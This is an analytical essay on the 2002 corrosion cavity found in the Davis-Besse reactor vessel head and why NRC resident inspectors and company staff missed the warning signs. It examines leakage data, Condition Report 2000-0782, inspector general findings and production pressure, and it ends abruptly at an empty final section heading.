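# The Davis-Besse reactor head corrosion and the limits of on-site nuclear inspection

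## The reactor, the leak and the inspectors on site

The Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station is a one-reactor plant on the shore of Lake Erie near Oak Harbor, Ohio. On 5 March 2002, workers there were repairing a cracked nozzle, one of the metal tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel, when the nozzle tipped sideways. They looked for the cause and found a cavity in the lid beside it, with a surface area of 20 to 30 square inches. Boric acid from leaking coolant had eaten through the full 6.63 inches of carbon steel that should have held the nozzle upright. Only the cladding, a thin stainless steel lining on the underside of the lid, remained to hold back the reactor's coolant, and it was not designed to do so.

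The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, had inspectors with permanent offices at the plant throughout the years the cavity grew, but they did not find it. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* of September 2002, the source of these measurements, concluded that the event was preventable. The NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014) ranks it among the most serious nuclear safety events in US history.

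### How the cavity came to light

The workers were looking for cracks in the nozzles, not corrosion. In August 2001 the NRC had asked operators of this type of reactor to address nozzle cracking, and Davis-Besse shut down on 16 February 2002 to refuel and inspect its nozzles. Ultrasonic tests showed cracks in five of the 69. Some of the cracks in nozzles 1, 2 and 3, near the centre of the lid, went right through the nozzle wall. Contractors began to machine away the damaged part of nozzle 3 from below.

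The NRC's Augmented Inspection Team (2002), a group of five that began work at the plant on 12 March, reconstructed what happened next. The cutting machine unexpectedly rotated by 15 degrees. The workers withdrew it and found nozzle 3 leaning on the flange of its neighbour. They removed the nozzle, dissolved the crust of boric acid on the lid with high-pressure hot water, and saw the hole. It ran five to seven inches down the curve of the lid and was four to five inches wide. The cladding at the bottom was between 0.24 and 0.38 inches thick and had bulged upwards by about 0.12 inches. A second, much smaller cavity behind nozzle 2 was a quarter of an inch deep.

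The NRC's documents differ slightly on the dates. The task force dated the discovery to 5 March. The *Overview of Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* dates the nozzle's tipping to 6 March and the sighting of the cavity to 7 March, while the NRC digest dates the sighting to 8 March. These differences don't affect the argument over responsibility.

### Borated coolant, nozzles and cracks

Davis-Besse is a pressurized water reactor. Its coolant is water that flows past the fuel in a closed loop at about 2,150 pounds per square inch, which keeps it liquid at some 600°F. The coolant carries heat to two steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water to make steam that drives the turbine. The coolant also helps control the nuclear reaction because it contains dissolved boric acid, and the boron in the acid absorbs neutrons. Fresh fuel is the most reactive, so operators begin each fuel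 cycle with a high concentration of boron and dilute it as the fuel is used up. At those concentrations, up to about 2,000 parts per million, the acid does little harm to the plant's metals.

The reactor vessel head is the bolted, removable lid of the vessel that holds the fuel. The control rods, which restrain the reaction mechanically, enter the vessel from above through nozzles in the head. The nozzles are tubes about four inches across, made of a nickel alloy called Alloy 600. Each nozzle fits tightly in its hole, and a weld at the inner surface of the head holds it in place and seals it.

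Each nozzle ends above the head in a bolted flange. Flanges at Davis-Besse had leaked throughout the plant's life, so boric acid on the head had a familiar and fairly harmless explanation. The top of the head was hard to see because an 18-foot-high enclosure stood on it, with a layer of insulation about two inches above the steel. To look under the insulation, workers pushed a small camera on a pole through five-by-seven-inch openings at the base of the enclosure.

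Alloy 600 resists ordinary corrosion well, but it can suffer stress corrosion cracking, in which metal under constant tension slowly cracks in surroundings that would not otherwise damage it. The tension here dates from manufacture, because a weld shrinks as it cools and can pull on the nozzle wall hard enough to begin deforming the metal. Heat speeds up the cracking, and Davis-Besse ran at 605°F, about three degrees hotter than most reactors by the same maker, Babcock & Wilcox. The batch of metal also mattered. Four of the five cracked nozzles came from a single batch, and at Oconee Unit 3, a Babcock & Wilcox reactor in South Carolina, inspectors had found cracks in 14 of 68 nozzles of the same material.

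The crack that led to the large cavity at Davis-Besse was axial, meaning that it ran along the nozzle. It reached about 1.3 inches above the weld, past the seal, so coolant could escape into the narrow gap between the nozzle and the surrounding steel. An axial crack mainly leaks, whereas a crack that runs around the nozzle is more dangerous to the nozzle itself because it can cut the tube in two.

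Once the pressure drops, hot coolant flashes to steam and leaves its boric acid behind. Dry white crystals do little damage to a hot vessel head, but concentrated acid that stays wet can corrode it. Above about 365°F, boric acid can melt into a thick fluid that still holds some water and can be highly corrosive. The acid dissolves carbon steel, but stainless steel resists it, which is why the cladding survived when the steel above it did not. The industry's estimates of how fast the steel could corrode turned out to be badly wrong.

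The NRC inspection team calculated that a leak of 0.001 gallons per minute, far below what the plant's instruments could detect, would deposit about 15 pounds of boric acid in a year. The most sensitive way to find such a leak was to look at the head, which worked only if someone had removed the old deposits.

The team concluded that stress corrosion probably cracked the nozzle, coolant leaked through the crack, and boric acid then corroded the head. The physical evidence for this is good, because the longest crack in nozzle 3 lined up with the long axis of the cavity and nozzle 2 showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. The timing is less certain. The team judged from corrosion products found around the plant that the process had been under way for at least four years. Investigators for the plant's operator estimated that cracking began in about 1990, give or take three years, and broke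 through the nozzle wall between 1994 and 1996. The NRC task force said that leaking flanges may also have contributed to the corrosion from above.

If the cladding had failed, it would have caused a loss-of-coolant accident, in which the water that cools the fuel escapes through a break and emergency systems must replace it before the fuel overheats. Three barriers separate the radioactive material from the public: the metal tubes around the fuel, the coolant boundary, and the containment building around the reactor. At Davis-Besse, the emergency systems and the other two barriers were still in place, but the vessel head no longer provided the safety margin it should have.

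### Who had to inspect the plant

FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, which held the licence, had the primary responsibility for safety. Ernst Volgenau, director of the NRC's Office of Inspection and Enforcement, had explained this long-standing principle to the agency's commissioners when he proposed the resident programme. In *NRC Inspection Alternatives*, Volgenau (1977) described an approach based on the belief that "safety cannot be inspected into a plant" and comes from cautious design, capable people and good management. The NRC's task was to make sure that the company met its responsibility, mostly by examining the company's own systems of control.

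An engineering code required the company to check the vessel head for leaks before restarting the reactor after each refueling outage, a planned shutdown about every two years. The company could do this without removing the head's insulation. Since 1988 the NRC had also expected it to run a programme for finding and controlling boric acid corrosion. The plant's licence allowed no leakage through the coolant boundary. If the company found any, it had six hours to stop the reaction and another 30 to cool the reactor down. But as the NRC task force later pointed out, no NRC procedure specifically required an inspector to watch the company examine the head or the nozzles.

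### Why the NRC put inspectors on site

Until the late 1970s, NRC inspectors worked from five regional offices and travelled to the plants. They spent about a quarter of their time on site and relied heavily on the companies' records. A trial that began in 1974 stationed two inspectors near four reactor sites. Its results led Volgenau's office to compare five arrangements, from the existing one to a permanent NRC presence in every control room.

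Volgenau recommended full-time inspectors at each site. This was forecast to more than double the hours inspectors spent on site and increase direct observation and measurement eightfold, for about 30 percent more money. Round-the-clock cover would have more than doubled the hours again, but it needed about 250 more people, and too little happened on the night shifts to keep a qualified inspector busy with useful work. The acknowledged drawback of the chosen option was that it carried the greatest risk, of the arrangements compared, that inspectors would lose their objectivity.

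The commissioners approved the plan in June 1977, and the first 20 inspectors started in the following fiscal year. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, the program expanded faster after the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. By 1981 every operating site had a resident inspector. At first, however, the accident also drew staff away. An NRC status report recorded 40 inspectors on site at the end of September 1979, against a goal of 49.

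Congress worried that a resident inspector might know too little about such a complex plant and might grow too close to the people who ran it. The NRC used specialists from its regional offices to address the first concern and limited the length of postings to address the second. The limit was three years at first and five years from 1981. Callan (1997) showed in *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* that keeping experienced inspectors had become the more pressing problem. In fiscal year 1997 the programme lost 22 percent of its inspectors, twice the rate of three years earlier. Junior residents had been at their current sites for an average of 1.4 years, and some new recruits had to complete their qualification after starting work.

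### The residents at Davis-Besse

The NRC planned for two inspectors at Davis-Besse, a senior resident inspector who led the site office and a resident inspector. From November 1998 to October 1999 there was only one. Inspectors from elsewhere helped to complete the core programme, but the NRC task force counted 1,422 hours of inspection at the plant in 1999, compared with an average of 2,558 at single-reactor sites in the region.

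According to an NRC backgrounder from December 2022, residents visit the control room, read the operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, walk through the plant and talk to employees about safety concerns. They also read the company's internal records of problems, which at Davis-Besse were called condition reports. The task force said that residents at a typical plant had to screen thousands of issues each year. The vessel head could be examined only during an outage, and the two Davis-Besse residents made a combined seven entries into the containment building in each of the 1998 and 2000 outages.

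Resident inspectors could influence the company's work by asking questions. In December 1998 the company planned to deal with a leaking valve without removing the insulation to check for corrosion. After an NRC inspector questioned the plan, the company removed the insulation and found a second leak around three quarters of the valve's seating area. Resident inspectors raise significant problems with the plant's operators and with their own managers, and the NRC then considers whether to take enforcement action.

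The resident inspectors reported to a branch chief at Region III, one of the agency's four regional offices. A senior project engineer supported the branch chief, who answered to a division director and the regional administrator. At headquarters, a project manager in the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation handled the plant's licence. Several people therefore had to pass on a resident's observation before it could affect the agency's view of the plant. From April 2000 they all worked under a new system, the Reactor Oversight Process, which combined regular baseline inspections with colour-rated findings and numerical performance indicators.

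### Chronology, 1996 to 2004

- April 1996: during a refueling outage, a company engineer reports boric acid on the vessel head and says that poor access prevents the full cleaning and inspection that the plant's procedure requires.
- April 1997: the NRC asks operators of pressurized water reactors how they plan to monitor nozzle cracking.
- May 1998: the company finds rust-brown deposits on the head and leaves some of them in place.
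- May to November 1999: air filters in the containment building collect fine particles, which a laboratory identifies as iron oxide.
- April 2000: the company cleans part of the head and restarts the reactor with deposits still around the central nozzles.
- Spring 2001: inspections at Oconee Unit 3 reveal extensive cracks running around several nozzles.
- 3 August 2001: the NRC issues Bulletin 2001-01, which recommends that the most susceptible plants, Davis-Besse among them, inspect their nozzles by 31 December.
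- 4 December 2001: after preparing an order to shut the plant down, the NRC accepts the company's case for running until 16 February 2002.
- 5 March 2002: nozzle 3 tips during repair.
- 13 March 2002: the NRC makes any restart subject to its approval.
- 3 May 2002: the Augmented Inspection Team's report appears.
- 30 September 2002: the task force reports.
- December 2002 and October 2003: the NRC's inspector general, its internal but independent investigator, issues two reports on the case.
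- February 2004: an NRC order allows the plant to restart, on condition that an outside organisation assesses its operations every year for five years. The reactor is generating power again in March.

The Augmented Inspection Team did not try to explain why the NRC had missed the damage. Its instructions excluded any examination of the regulatory process, and one of its five members was the resident inspector at Davis-Besse. It therefore directed its criticism at the company.

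Four explanations of the wider failure have since emerged: that the inspectors on site did not act on what they saw, that the company hid the problem and put production first, that the NRC did not combine what its staff knew, and that everyone involved made the same technical error about boric acid on a hot vessel head. They can all be true. The NRC task force's three main conclusions concerned the company, the agency and the neglect of earlier experience across the industry. None singled out the resident inspectors, though the task force wrote that they had been "in a unique position" to know what was needed to recognise the leak.

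## The warning signs, and the view that the on-site inspectors should have acted on them

The NRC task force criticised one of the resident inspectors, though not in its main conclusions. It wrote that the former senior resident inspector learned of boric acid deposits on the vessel head at the start of the spring 2000 refueling outage, but did not tell his supervisor or follow up. It also wrote that the agency had known for years about signs of active coolant leakage at Davis-Besse, and that NRC staff had reviewed some of these signs individually during routine inspections. The task force thought that inspections focused on these signs might have led the agency to the leaking nozzles and the damaged head.

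In *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), the General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, reached the firmer conclusion that the NRC should have identified or prevented the corrosion. Its auditors had interviewed regional and headquarters officials and the resident inspector who worked at the plant while the head was corroding. The resident inspectors had known about deposits on the head and air monitors clogged with boric acid, but had not recognised what these might mean. Whether that criticism is fair depends on how much they could have worked out from the information they had.

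### Where the leak left its traces

Operators regularly calculate how much water a reactor's coolant system has lost and subtract the losses they can trace. The rest is unidentified leakage, measured in gallons per minute (gpm). Coolant that escapes as steam also carries boric acid into the air of the containment building. Some of the acid settles on the containment air coolers, which keep the building's temperature down, and workers have to wash it off before it blocks the coolers. Some collects on the filters of the monitors that sample the air for radioactivity. All of these signs appeared at Davis-Besse in the late 1990s, after deposits had appeared on the vessel head.

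| Sign | When | What plant staff found | Who knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits on the vessel head | April 1996 | Boric acid that poor access kept workers from fully removing | The company |
| Deposits on the vessel head | May 1998 | Rust-brown boric acid, some of which stayed in place | The company |
| Unidentified leakage | Late 1990s to February 2002 | Normally below 0.1 gpm; a peak of 0.8 gpm; then 0.1 to 0.3 gpm until the shutdown | The company; the NRC knew of signs of active leakage |
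| Fouled air coolers | From November 1998 | 17 cleanings by May 1999 and 11 more later | The company; the NRC knew of recurring boric acid leakage |
| Clogged monitor filters | From 1999 | Filters that once lasted a month clogged within days | The company and the resident inspectors |
| Rust on the filters | 1999 | Fine particles that a laboratory identified as iron oxide | The company |
| Deposits on the vessel head | April 2000 | About 15 gallons of red-brown boric acid | The company and both resident inspectors |

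Counts of the cooler cleanings differ. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reported nine for 1999. It also quoted a preliminary notice in which the NRC said that evidence of the corrosion had been present since at least 1998.

Plant staff had already measured the leakage, washed the coolers and changed the filters, and in April 2000 they had written up the deposits on the head, so the resident inspectors did not have to discover these signs themselves. An inspector's role would have been to ask whether the company's explanations for them could all be true at once.

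### What the signs implied together

Each sign had an ordinary explanation. A reactor has many valves and seals that can leak a little, so a small loss of coolant from an unknown place was no cause for alarm. Fouled coolers showed that some of the coolant was reaching the air, but not where it was leaking from.

The iron oxide was more informative. Boric acid dries white. If the particles on a filter are rust, carbon steel is corroding somewhere in the building and shedding enough rust for the air to carry. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the company attributed the reddish-brown colour of the acid on the coolers to corrosion of the coolers themselves. The coolers were wet and dirty, so this was a reasonable, though limited, explanation.

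The company attributed the red-brown deposits on the vessel head, which had flowed out from under the insulation, to coolant dripping from leaking flanges above. A flange leak would explain the boric acid on the head but not its colour, unless the acid had also touched carbon steel on its way down, and the most obvious carbon steel below the flanges was the head.

Together, the signs were a leak that continued after repairs, carbon steel corroding at an unknown location, and rust-coloured acid coming off a large carbon steel component that nobody had been able to examine properly. The sensible next step was to remove all the acid and look at the bare steel, and an inspector did not need to conclude that the head had a hole in it to see that. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the company later said that nobody had recognised the collective significance of the signs.

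The leak had no definite source, and its size made the question more pressing. At 0.3 gpm a plant loses about 430 gallons of coolant a day. The NRC's inspection team had calculated that a leak of 0.001 gpm leaves about 15 pounds of boric acid in a year, so a leak 300 times as large would leave around 4,500 pounds if all of it evaporated inside the building.

The same arithmetic also weakens the case against the inspectors. A cracked nozzle leaking 0.001 gpm would have supplied one part in 300 of the total, too little for operators to see it start or stop in their figures. The leak rate was a reason to look for a source, but only the colour and position of the deposits could have pointed to a nozzle.

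### Condition Report 2000-0782

Davis-Besse began its twelfth refueling outage in April 2000. On 1 April, with the reactor shut down but still hot, company staff walked through the containment building and found numerous small leaks around valve stems. On 5 April they made their first inspection of the vessel head. They recorded their findings in Condition Report 2000-0782, which was a few pages long with photographs attached.

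Boric acid had run out through the openings at the base of the enclosure on the head and pooled on the rim where the head bolts to the vessel. Staff described the acid as red-brown and "lava like". It was about an inch and a half thick at the worst opening, on the east side. They put the total at about 15 gallons, of which perhaps a quarter of a pint had run down the side and onto the floor. All of the acid seemed dry and the bolts unharmed. A first look through the openings showed clumps of acid on the east and south sides of the head.

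On 6 April the contractor Framatome finished filming the control rod drives, the mechanisms bolted to the nozzle flanges. From the film, two company engineers and a Framatome employee identified five leaking drives, labelled by grid position. F10 was the main source, and there was positive evidence of limited leaks at D10, C11 and F8. The fifth, G9, was harder to judge because boric acid had piled up on the insulation and the camera could not get underneath the flange. There was acid below the flange but none on its vertical faces. They concluded that G9 was very probably leaking too.

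Acid below a flange, with none on its sides, could have come from a leak at the underside of the flange or from somewhere else. The deposits had hidden the evidence that would have shown which, and the engineers relied on the explanation they already had.

They recommended replacing the gaskets and machining the flange faces where steam had cut into the metal. They judged that the flanges had contributed only a small part of the plant's unidentified leakage, which had stayed at about 0.3 gpm for most of the operating cycle, and that all the drives were fit for use. They decided not to warn other plants because they and a Framatome representative agreed that flange leaks had been common in the industry since about 1980 and that this one was nothing new.

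The engineers did not explain in their typed evaluation why the acid was red. But apart from the iron oxide on the filters, they had put almost everything needed for the wider inference in that one document: the leak rate, the amount of acid, its colour and the part of the head they could not see. The evaluation matters so much to the case against the inspectors because a resident inspector who read it could have noticed that something was missing from the explanation without remembering the 1999 cooler cleanings.

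### What the inspectors did with it

Both resident inspector posts were filled when the outage started, after a vacancy the previous year. An NRC inspection report (2000) covering 26 January to 1 April lists a senior resident inspector and a resident inspector. During the outage, plant staff showed the resident inspector a photograph of rust and boric acid on the vessel head. GAO later printed the photograph.

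The NRC's inspector general investigated the episode in his second Davis-Besse inquiry. His first, in December 2002, dealt with the decision to let the plant keep running in 2001. In the report of that first inquiry, which *Davis-Besse* (Arora, 2013) reproduces, the investigators stated that they had not reviewed the actions or omissions that might have led to the damage. The second inquiry covered only the NRC's oversight during the April 2000 outage. The NRC released that report on 21 October 2003 (NRC, 2003).

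Samuel Collins, the deputy executive director in charge of reactor programmes, answered the inquiry's five findings for the NRC staff. His *Response to Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry Case No. 03-02S* (2004) listed each finding beside the measures the agency had taken or planned.

Two of the findings concerned the inspectors at the plant. The senior resident inspector and the resident inspector had both reviewed Condition Report 2000-0782 during the outage, but neither had recognised the significance of the corrosion it described. A third inspector, a specialist in in-service inspection (how a company examines its welds and pressure-bearing parts), had "possibly" reviewed it too. None of them passed the information to managers at Region III, so headquarters staff did not have it in November 2001 when they decided to let Davis-Besse run past the end of the year.

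The other three findings concerned headquarters and regional managers. Headquarters had written to the companies about boric acid corrosion in 1988 and nozzle cracking in 1997, but it had not added either subject to its own inspection programme. Managers at Region III had not communicated effectively with one another about boric acid at Davis-Besse. While planning inspections for the 2000 outage, they had reviewed reports of recurring boric acid leakage and its effects on the plant's components. One report described a company action plan to resolve the problem, but the managers did not send anyone to check that the company had completed it.

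The inspector general also found that the residents had given Region III "numerous accounts" of boric acid leakage and corrosion. This is compatible with the task force's criticism of the senior resident for not keeping his supervisor informed. The residents had often told the region about leakage and corrosion in general, but they did not tell it about the deposits on the vessel head in April 2000.

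The inspectors had already reported boric acid repeatedly and had no obvious reason to keep quiet about one more case, which makes it harder to attribute the omission to timidity or indifference. GAO's explanation fits better: it found that the inspectors did not fully report the signs because they did not know the signs could indicate a significant problem. To someone who believed that flanges leaked and that dry acid did little harm, the photographs would have looked like a messier version of something the region had already heard about.

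### The argument between the staff and the inspector general

Collins accepted that the agency needed to improve but objected to the inquiry's focus on inspection. He wrote that Davis-Besse had been "an institutional failure on the part of the NRC". The task force had found problems in many of the agency's activities, and he believed its recommendations already covered the inspector general's five points.

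His main remedy for the two findings about the inspectors was training. The NRC had issued a module on boric acid corrosion, which inspectors had to read and sign. A second module, on keeping a questioning attitude, drew on the report into the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*. Inspectors would also have to examine three to six of a company's problems in depth each year and write a report on equipment trends every six months. The first trend review was due in June 2004.

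The inspector general, Hubert Bell, replied to the NRC's chairman on 2 February in *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* (Bell, 2004). He agreed that the failure was institutional, but complained that the agency had treated boric acid as the problem, when the inquiry had found that people at different levels of the NRC did not tell each other what they knew. Headquarters had not told the regions what it required of the companies. A resident inspector had reported bad conditions at the plant to his regional manager, but other regional managers were not told.

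Bell wrote that the inspectors' failure to understand the condition report and pass it on was a direct result of poor communication by NRC management. He argued that if they had known about the agency's work on coolant leakage and boric acid, they "would have recognized the significance" of the report and brought it to the region's attention.

This argument largely moves the blame from the site office to headquarters and the region, and it has considerable merit. Headquarters knew that boric acid could hide a leaking nozzle. An inspector who knew that would have had a specific reason to care about acid on the head.

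But no one can be as certain as Bell's "would have" implies. Headquarters staff had the information the inspectors lacked, and they too thought dry acid on a hot head was mainly a nuisance. A better-briefed resident might have worried that the deposits were covering a crack, but it is less certain that he would have worried about the steel corroding. The difference may not matter in practice, because either worry leads to cleaning and examining the head.

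Collins and Bell also disagreed about the remedy, which depends on why the inspectors stayed silent in April 2000. A course on boric acid would help if they stayed silent because they knew too little about it. But if they knew too little because information did not move through the agency, the next case could involve a material or component that no training module covered. The residents' earlier reports stopped with a regional manager, which supports Bell, because training the residents would not have changed that.

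### The defence of the inspectors

The most obvious defence of the inspectors is that they had a lot to read. If the company numbered its condition reports in sequence, it had opened nearly 800 by 5 April 2000, or about eight a day since New Year. The task force's figure of thousands of issues a year at a typical plant implies a similar rate. An outage adds to the load because workers open equipment they cannot reach at other times. The two resident inspectors entered the containment building seven times between them during this outage, and also had to cover the rest of the plant.

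The volume of reports explains why a resident inspector might skim one. It is a weaker explanation here, because the inspector general found that both residents had reviewed this particular report and at least one of them had seen a photograph. They had singled the report out but lacked a reason to pursue it further.

The inspectors also had the company's explanation, which seemed plausible given the plant's history of flange leaks. The engineers had film of the drives, had identified five suspect positions and had planned a repair for each. The contractor agreed that the problem was familiar. An NRC inspector without special training in corrosion would have needed some confidence to tell the engineers and the contractor that they had missed something.

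The licence allowed 1 gpm of unidentified leakage, and the plant was leaking about 0.3 gpm. Inspectors enforce requirements, and the company seemed to be meeting this one comfortably. However, the licence allowed no leakage at all through the coolant boundary, which included the nozzles. As long as the source of the leak was unknown, nobody could say whether the plant was breaking that rule.

The inspectors had little useful guidance. No procedure required them to watch the company examine the head, and the inspector general found that headquarters had left boric acid and nozzle cracking out of the inspection programme. The NRC task force also blamed weaknesses, "actual and perceived", in the guidance on inspection, enforcement and assessment. A requirement to study a few problems in depth every year came only after the cavity had appeared. In April 2000, a resident inspector therefore had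 to decide for himself whether the red-brown deposits were worth his time.

The residents also had to learn the new Reactor Oversight Process that month, during an outage, which probably added to their workload in an already bad month. But the change is a weak explanation for the missed report. The inspector general did not attribute the miss to the new system in any of the five findings, and the older signs had already gone more than a year without a focused inspection under the old system.

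Hindsight affects all the official accounts. The task force, the inspector general and GAO knew about the cavity when they read the condition report, and anyone who knows about it cannot easily see the photographs as the resident inspectors did. It would be unfair to say that the inspectors should have diagnosed corrosion of the vessel head, because neither the companies that built and ran these reactors nor the NRC's own specialists had expected damage on this scale.

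A narrower criticism still holds despite these points. The company's boric acid control programme required it to clean and inspect the head, and the NRC's inspection team later found that the company had not done so effectively. A resident inspector who knew of this requirement and had seen the photographs could have asked whether the head would be clean before the reactor restarted, even without a theory about corrosion.

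An NRC inspector had asked this sort of question about the leaking valve in December 1998. The plant had also had a warning that year, when boric acid corroded fasteners on a spray valve. Asking about the head in 2000 would therefore have been ordinary work for a resident inspector. It is reasonable to say that the two residents should have asked, and also that their agency had given them very little reason to think of it.

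### Whether acting would have changed anything

The task force criticised the senior resident inspector for two omissions, and they would probably have had different consequences if he had acted.

Even if he had told his supervisor, the region could easily have failed to follow up. Region III had already received many accounts of boric acid from the site and had not sent anyone to check on the company's action plan. Bell reports that a regional manager who heard about bad conditions at the plant did not tell his colleagues. NRC officials told GAO that even if other staff had been informed, the agency would have acted only if it considered the signs a significant safety concern. In the spring of 2000, it did not consider them one.

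GAO pointed out that some people who were never told might have recognised the problem. The NRC had staff who followed nozzle cracking closely. But a report from Davis-Besse had to go through the regional office to reach them, and there is little sign that the office would have passed it on.

He might have achieved more by following the matter up himself and insisting on seeing the head after cleaning. The NRC inspection team estimated that the corrosion had probably been under way for at least two years by April 2000, though nobody knows how large the cavity was by then. With the acid gone from around the central nozzles, workers would have had a fair chance of seeing damage to the steel, or at least fresh acid around a nozzle. Even if nothing looked wrong, a clean head would have been useful, because any deposit found at the next outage would have been new.

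The condition report could have mattered again in the autumn of 2001. According to the December 2002 inquiry in Arora, the company's argument for delaying its nozzle inspections relied largely on the condition of the nozzles and the head in the outages of 1996, 1998 and 2000. The company sent the NRC photographs from those outages, but headquarters staff found them too poor to justify an exception. Those staff did not know that the NRC's on-site inspectors had reviewed the report, with photographs, of red-brown acid flowing out from under the head's insulation during the 2000 outage.

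It's impossible to say what headquarters would have done with the condition report. Several officials there told the inspector general's investigators that they were reluctant to order a shutdown without proof of a leak, which the report did not provide. But it would have given them a reason to doubt that anyone had been able to inspect the nozzles properly in 2000. Depriving headquarters of that information was probably the most serious result of the residents' silence, but they could not have foreseen this in April 2000, 16 months before the bulletin that made the question urgent.

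### Capture or misplaced trust

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the interests of the companies it is supposed to oversee. The NRC limited how long resident inspectors could stay at a posting to guard against a form of this.

The available evidence mostly counts against capture as an explanation for the failure at Davis-Besse. The residents do not seem to have gone easy on the company by holding back bad news or avoiding awkward questions. They sent the region numerous accounts of leakage and corrosion, and in December 1998 the inspector asked the valve question even though it put the company to extra trouble. The inspector general found that the inspectors did not recognise the significance of the condition report and did not pass it on, but none of the five findings was that an inspector had concealed something he knew to be serious.

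The specialist in in-service inspection was not based at the plant. If he did review the condition report, he too read about the deposits and failed to see the danger, and long familiarity with the company's staff can't explain his failure. The managers at Region III, who were further away still, did not act on the reports they had.

It is harder to dismiss the milder argument that an inspector who works beside a company's engineers every day may come to accept their explanations too readily, without noticing any bias in himself. An outside observer would find it hard to tell this apart from an inspector accepting an explanation because he is busy and has had no training in the subject. The evidence does not rule out that familiarity played some part in April 2000.

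There is better evidence that the whole agency trusted the company. According to GAO, the NRC consistently rated the operator of Davis-Besse a "good performer" in the years when the head was probably corroding, and as a result it carried out fewer inspections and asked fewer questions. The residents worked under that assessment, in a programme designed to test the company's own controls. In that context, Condition Report 2000-0782 was reassuring. Plant staff had found a problem, written it down, identified a cause and planned a repair, as a company with working controls should. The diagnosis was weak, but to find that out an inspector had to question the engineering as well as the paperwork.

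Misplaced trust therefore fits the evidence about the resident inspectors better than regulatory capture does. The strongest evidence that the NRC gave weight to the company's interests concerns headquarters. The inspector general found that a wish to spare the company expense strongly influenced headquarters' 2001 decision.

This kind of trust depends on accurate records. The company later recorded that cleaning had removed the boric acid from between the head and its insulation, and that nobody had noted any damage to the surface. An inspector who followed up the deposits through the paperwork would have found that entry and could reasonably have considered the matter closed, but the reactor had gone back into service with acid still packed around the nozzles at the centre of the head.

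## The view that the company hid the problem and put production first

By January 2006, almost four years after workers found the cavity, the NRC had not disciplined any of its staff over Davis-Besse. Martin Virgilio, an NRC deputy executive director, said discipline was unnecessary because the company "was not forthright with us", according to the Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006). The NRC (2006) also described the company's failure to provide complete information as central to the matter in a public statement.

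The case for this view is strong. NRC inspectors depended on the company's records, and on its cameras to see under the head's insulation. A federal rule required everything the company sent the NRC to be "complete and accurate in all material respects", but the agency could check only a sample. False records would have misled even a careful inspector. The company also had a financial reason to avoid bad news, because a longer or earlier shutdown meant buying replacement power.

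### The work the company put off

One of the NRC task force's three conclusions was that the company had failed to make sure safety issues received proper attention. According to the NRC digest, the company also frequently deferred inspections, maintenance and modifications that could have prevented the corrosion or revealed it earlier.

The most important modification would have opened up access to the head. The federal appeals court's opinion in *United States v. Geisen*, which the NRC (2010) filed in its own proceedings against Geisen, gives the fullest account of why the plant needed it. In 1996 the engineer Prasoon Goyal watched a monitor while two technicians pushed a camera across the head. They had one hour because of radiation exposure limits. Goyal estimated that he had seen 50 or 60 percent of the surface. He wrote a condition report explaining that the plant could not fully carry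 out its boric acid procedure, and suggested changes such as installing access doors.

The company dealt with his suggestion through Request for Modification 94-0025, which, judging by its number, was already about two years old, but it never made the change. In 2001 Goyal was still writing to colleagues about it. He pointed out that Davis-Besse had the only Babcock & Wilcox reactor without access doors on its head, and that another engineer, Andrew Siemaszko, wanted three large holes cut in the enclosure.

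Managers had read Goyal's 1996 report and understood why a clean head mattered. According to the NRC inspection team, they wrote that nozzle cracking was a significant issue but unlikely for the time being. To make any later leak visible, they told staff to remove the acid "as best we can" while keeping radiation doses low. The concern about radiation was legitimate, so commercial pressure wasn't the only reason for hurried work on the head. But access doors would probably have shortened the job in every later outage, so limiting radiation doses was also a reason to install them.

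The company's own repairs made its usual explanation for the acid, leaking flanges, less plausible. From 1990 it fitted leaking flanges with a new type of gasket, and in 1996 it replaced the last of the old gaskets. Staff found no leaking flanges that year and only one in 1998, which they left unrepaired. Yet the acid on the head increased between 1994 and 1996, and again between 1996 and 1998. The NRC inspection team observed that any acid not from the flanges must have come from somewhere else, such as a cracked nozzle, and that the company had apparently not deduced this. In 2000, when five flanges were thought to be leaking, the doubtful one at position G9 belonged to nozzle 3.

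Staff did look for the source of the unidentified leakage. Part of its rise to 0.8 gpm had a known cause. In October 1998 the company bypassed a drain line, which let leakage from relief valves escape into the containment building. The rate fell after workers reconnected the line in May 1999, but not to its earlier level. Staff searched the building but did not find a definite source. The company attributed the leakage to the flanges, partly because the plant's leak rate was close to the industry average. It continued to wash the air coolers and change the filters, which dealt with the effects of the leak and kept the reactor running.

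The most serious decision came in the spring of 2000. Siemaszko, who was in charge of cleaning the head, placed a formal hold on it that required action before the reactor could restart. David Geisen, the manager of design engineering, lifted the hold, writing that workers would clean off all the deposits before the restart. They used heated water and crowbars, but a video made afterwards showed that deposits remained.

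Production pressure may not explain all this, because people also put off work they think is unimportant. Staff told the NRC inspection team that they had treated the head less rigorously than other components because acid had lain on it for years without causing trouble. Someone who believed that would not have thought he was trading safety for output when he let the reactor restart. The pressure to produce power probably made the belief easier to hold, and it meant that nobody had to test it.

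### The cost of stopping early

The evidence about money is more direct for the autumn of 2001, when the NRC wanted the most susceptible plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. In the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2006), the company accepted that it had planned a 34-day outage from the end of March 2002 and had calculated that one starting in January would last 45 days and cost more, mainly because of the price of replacement power.

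Steven Moffitt, the plant's director of technical services, later testified that stopping the reactor before the end of the fuel cycle would have had "quite severe" consequences. The company would have had to remove fuel before using it fully, and he expected the disruption to affect fuel cycles for decades. He also mentioned doubts about the supply of new fuel, workers' exposure to radiation, and the effect of a Christmas outage on morale. Geisen told an NRC investigator that the site vice-president was "very upset" when NRC staff telephoned on 28 September to urge an earlier shutdown. Managers then became more involved in answering the agency.

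### What the company told the NRC

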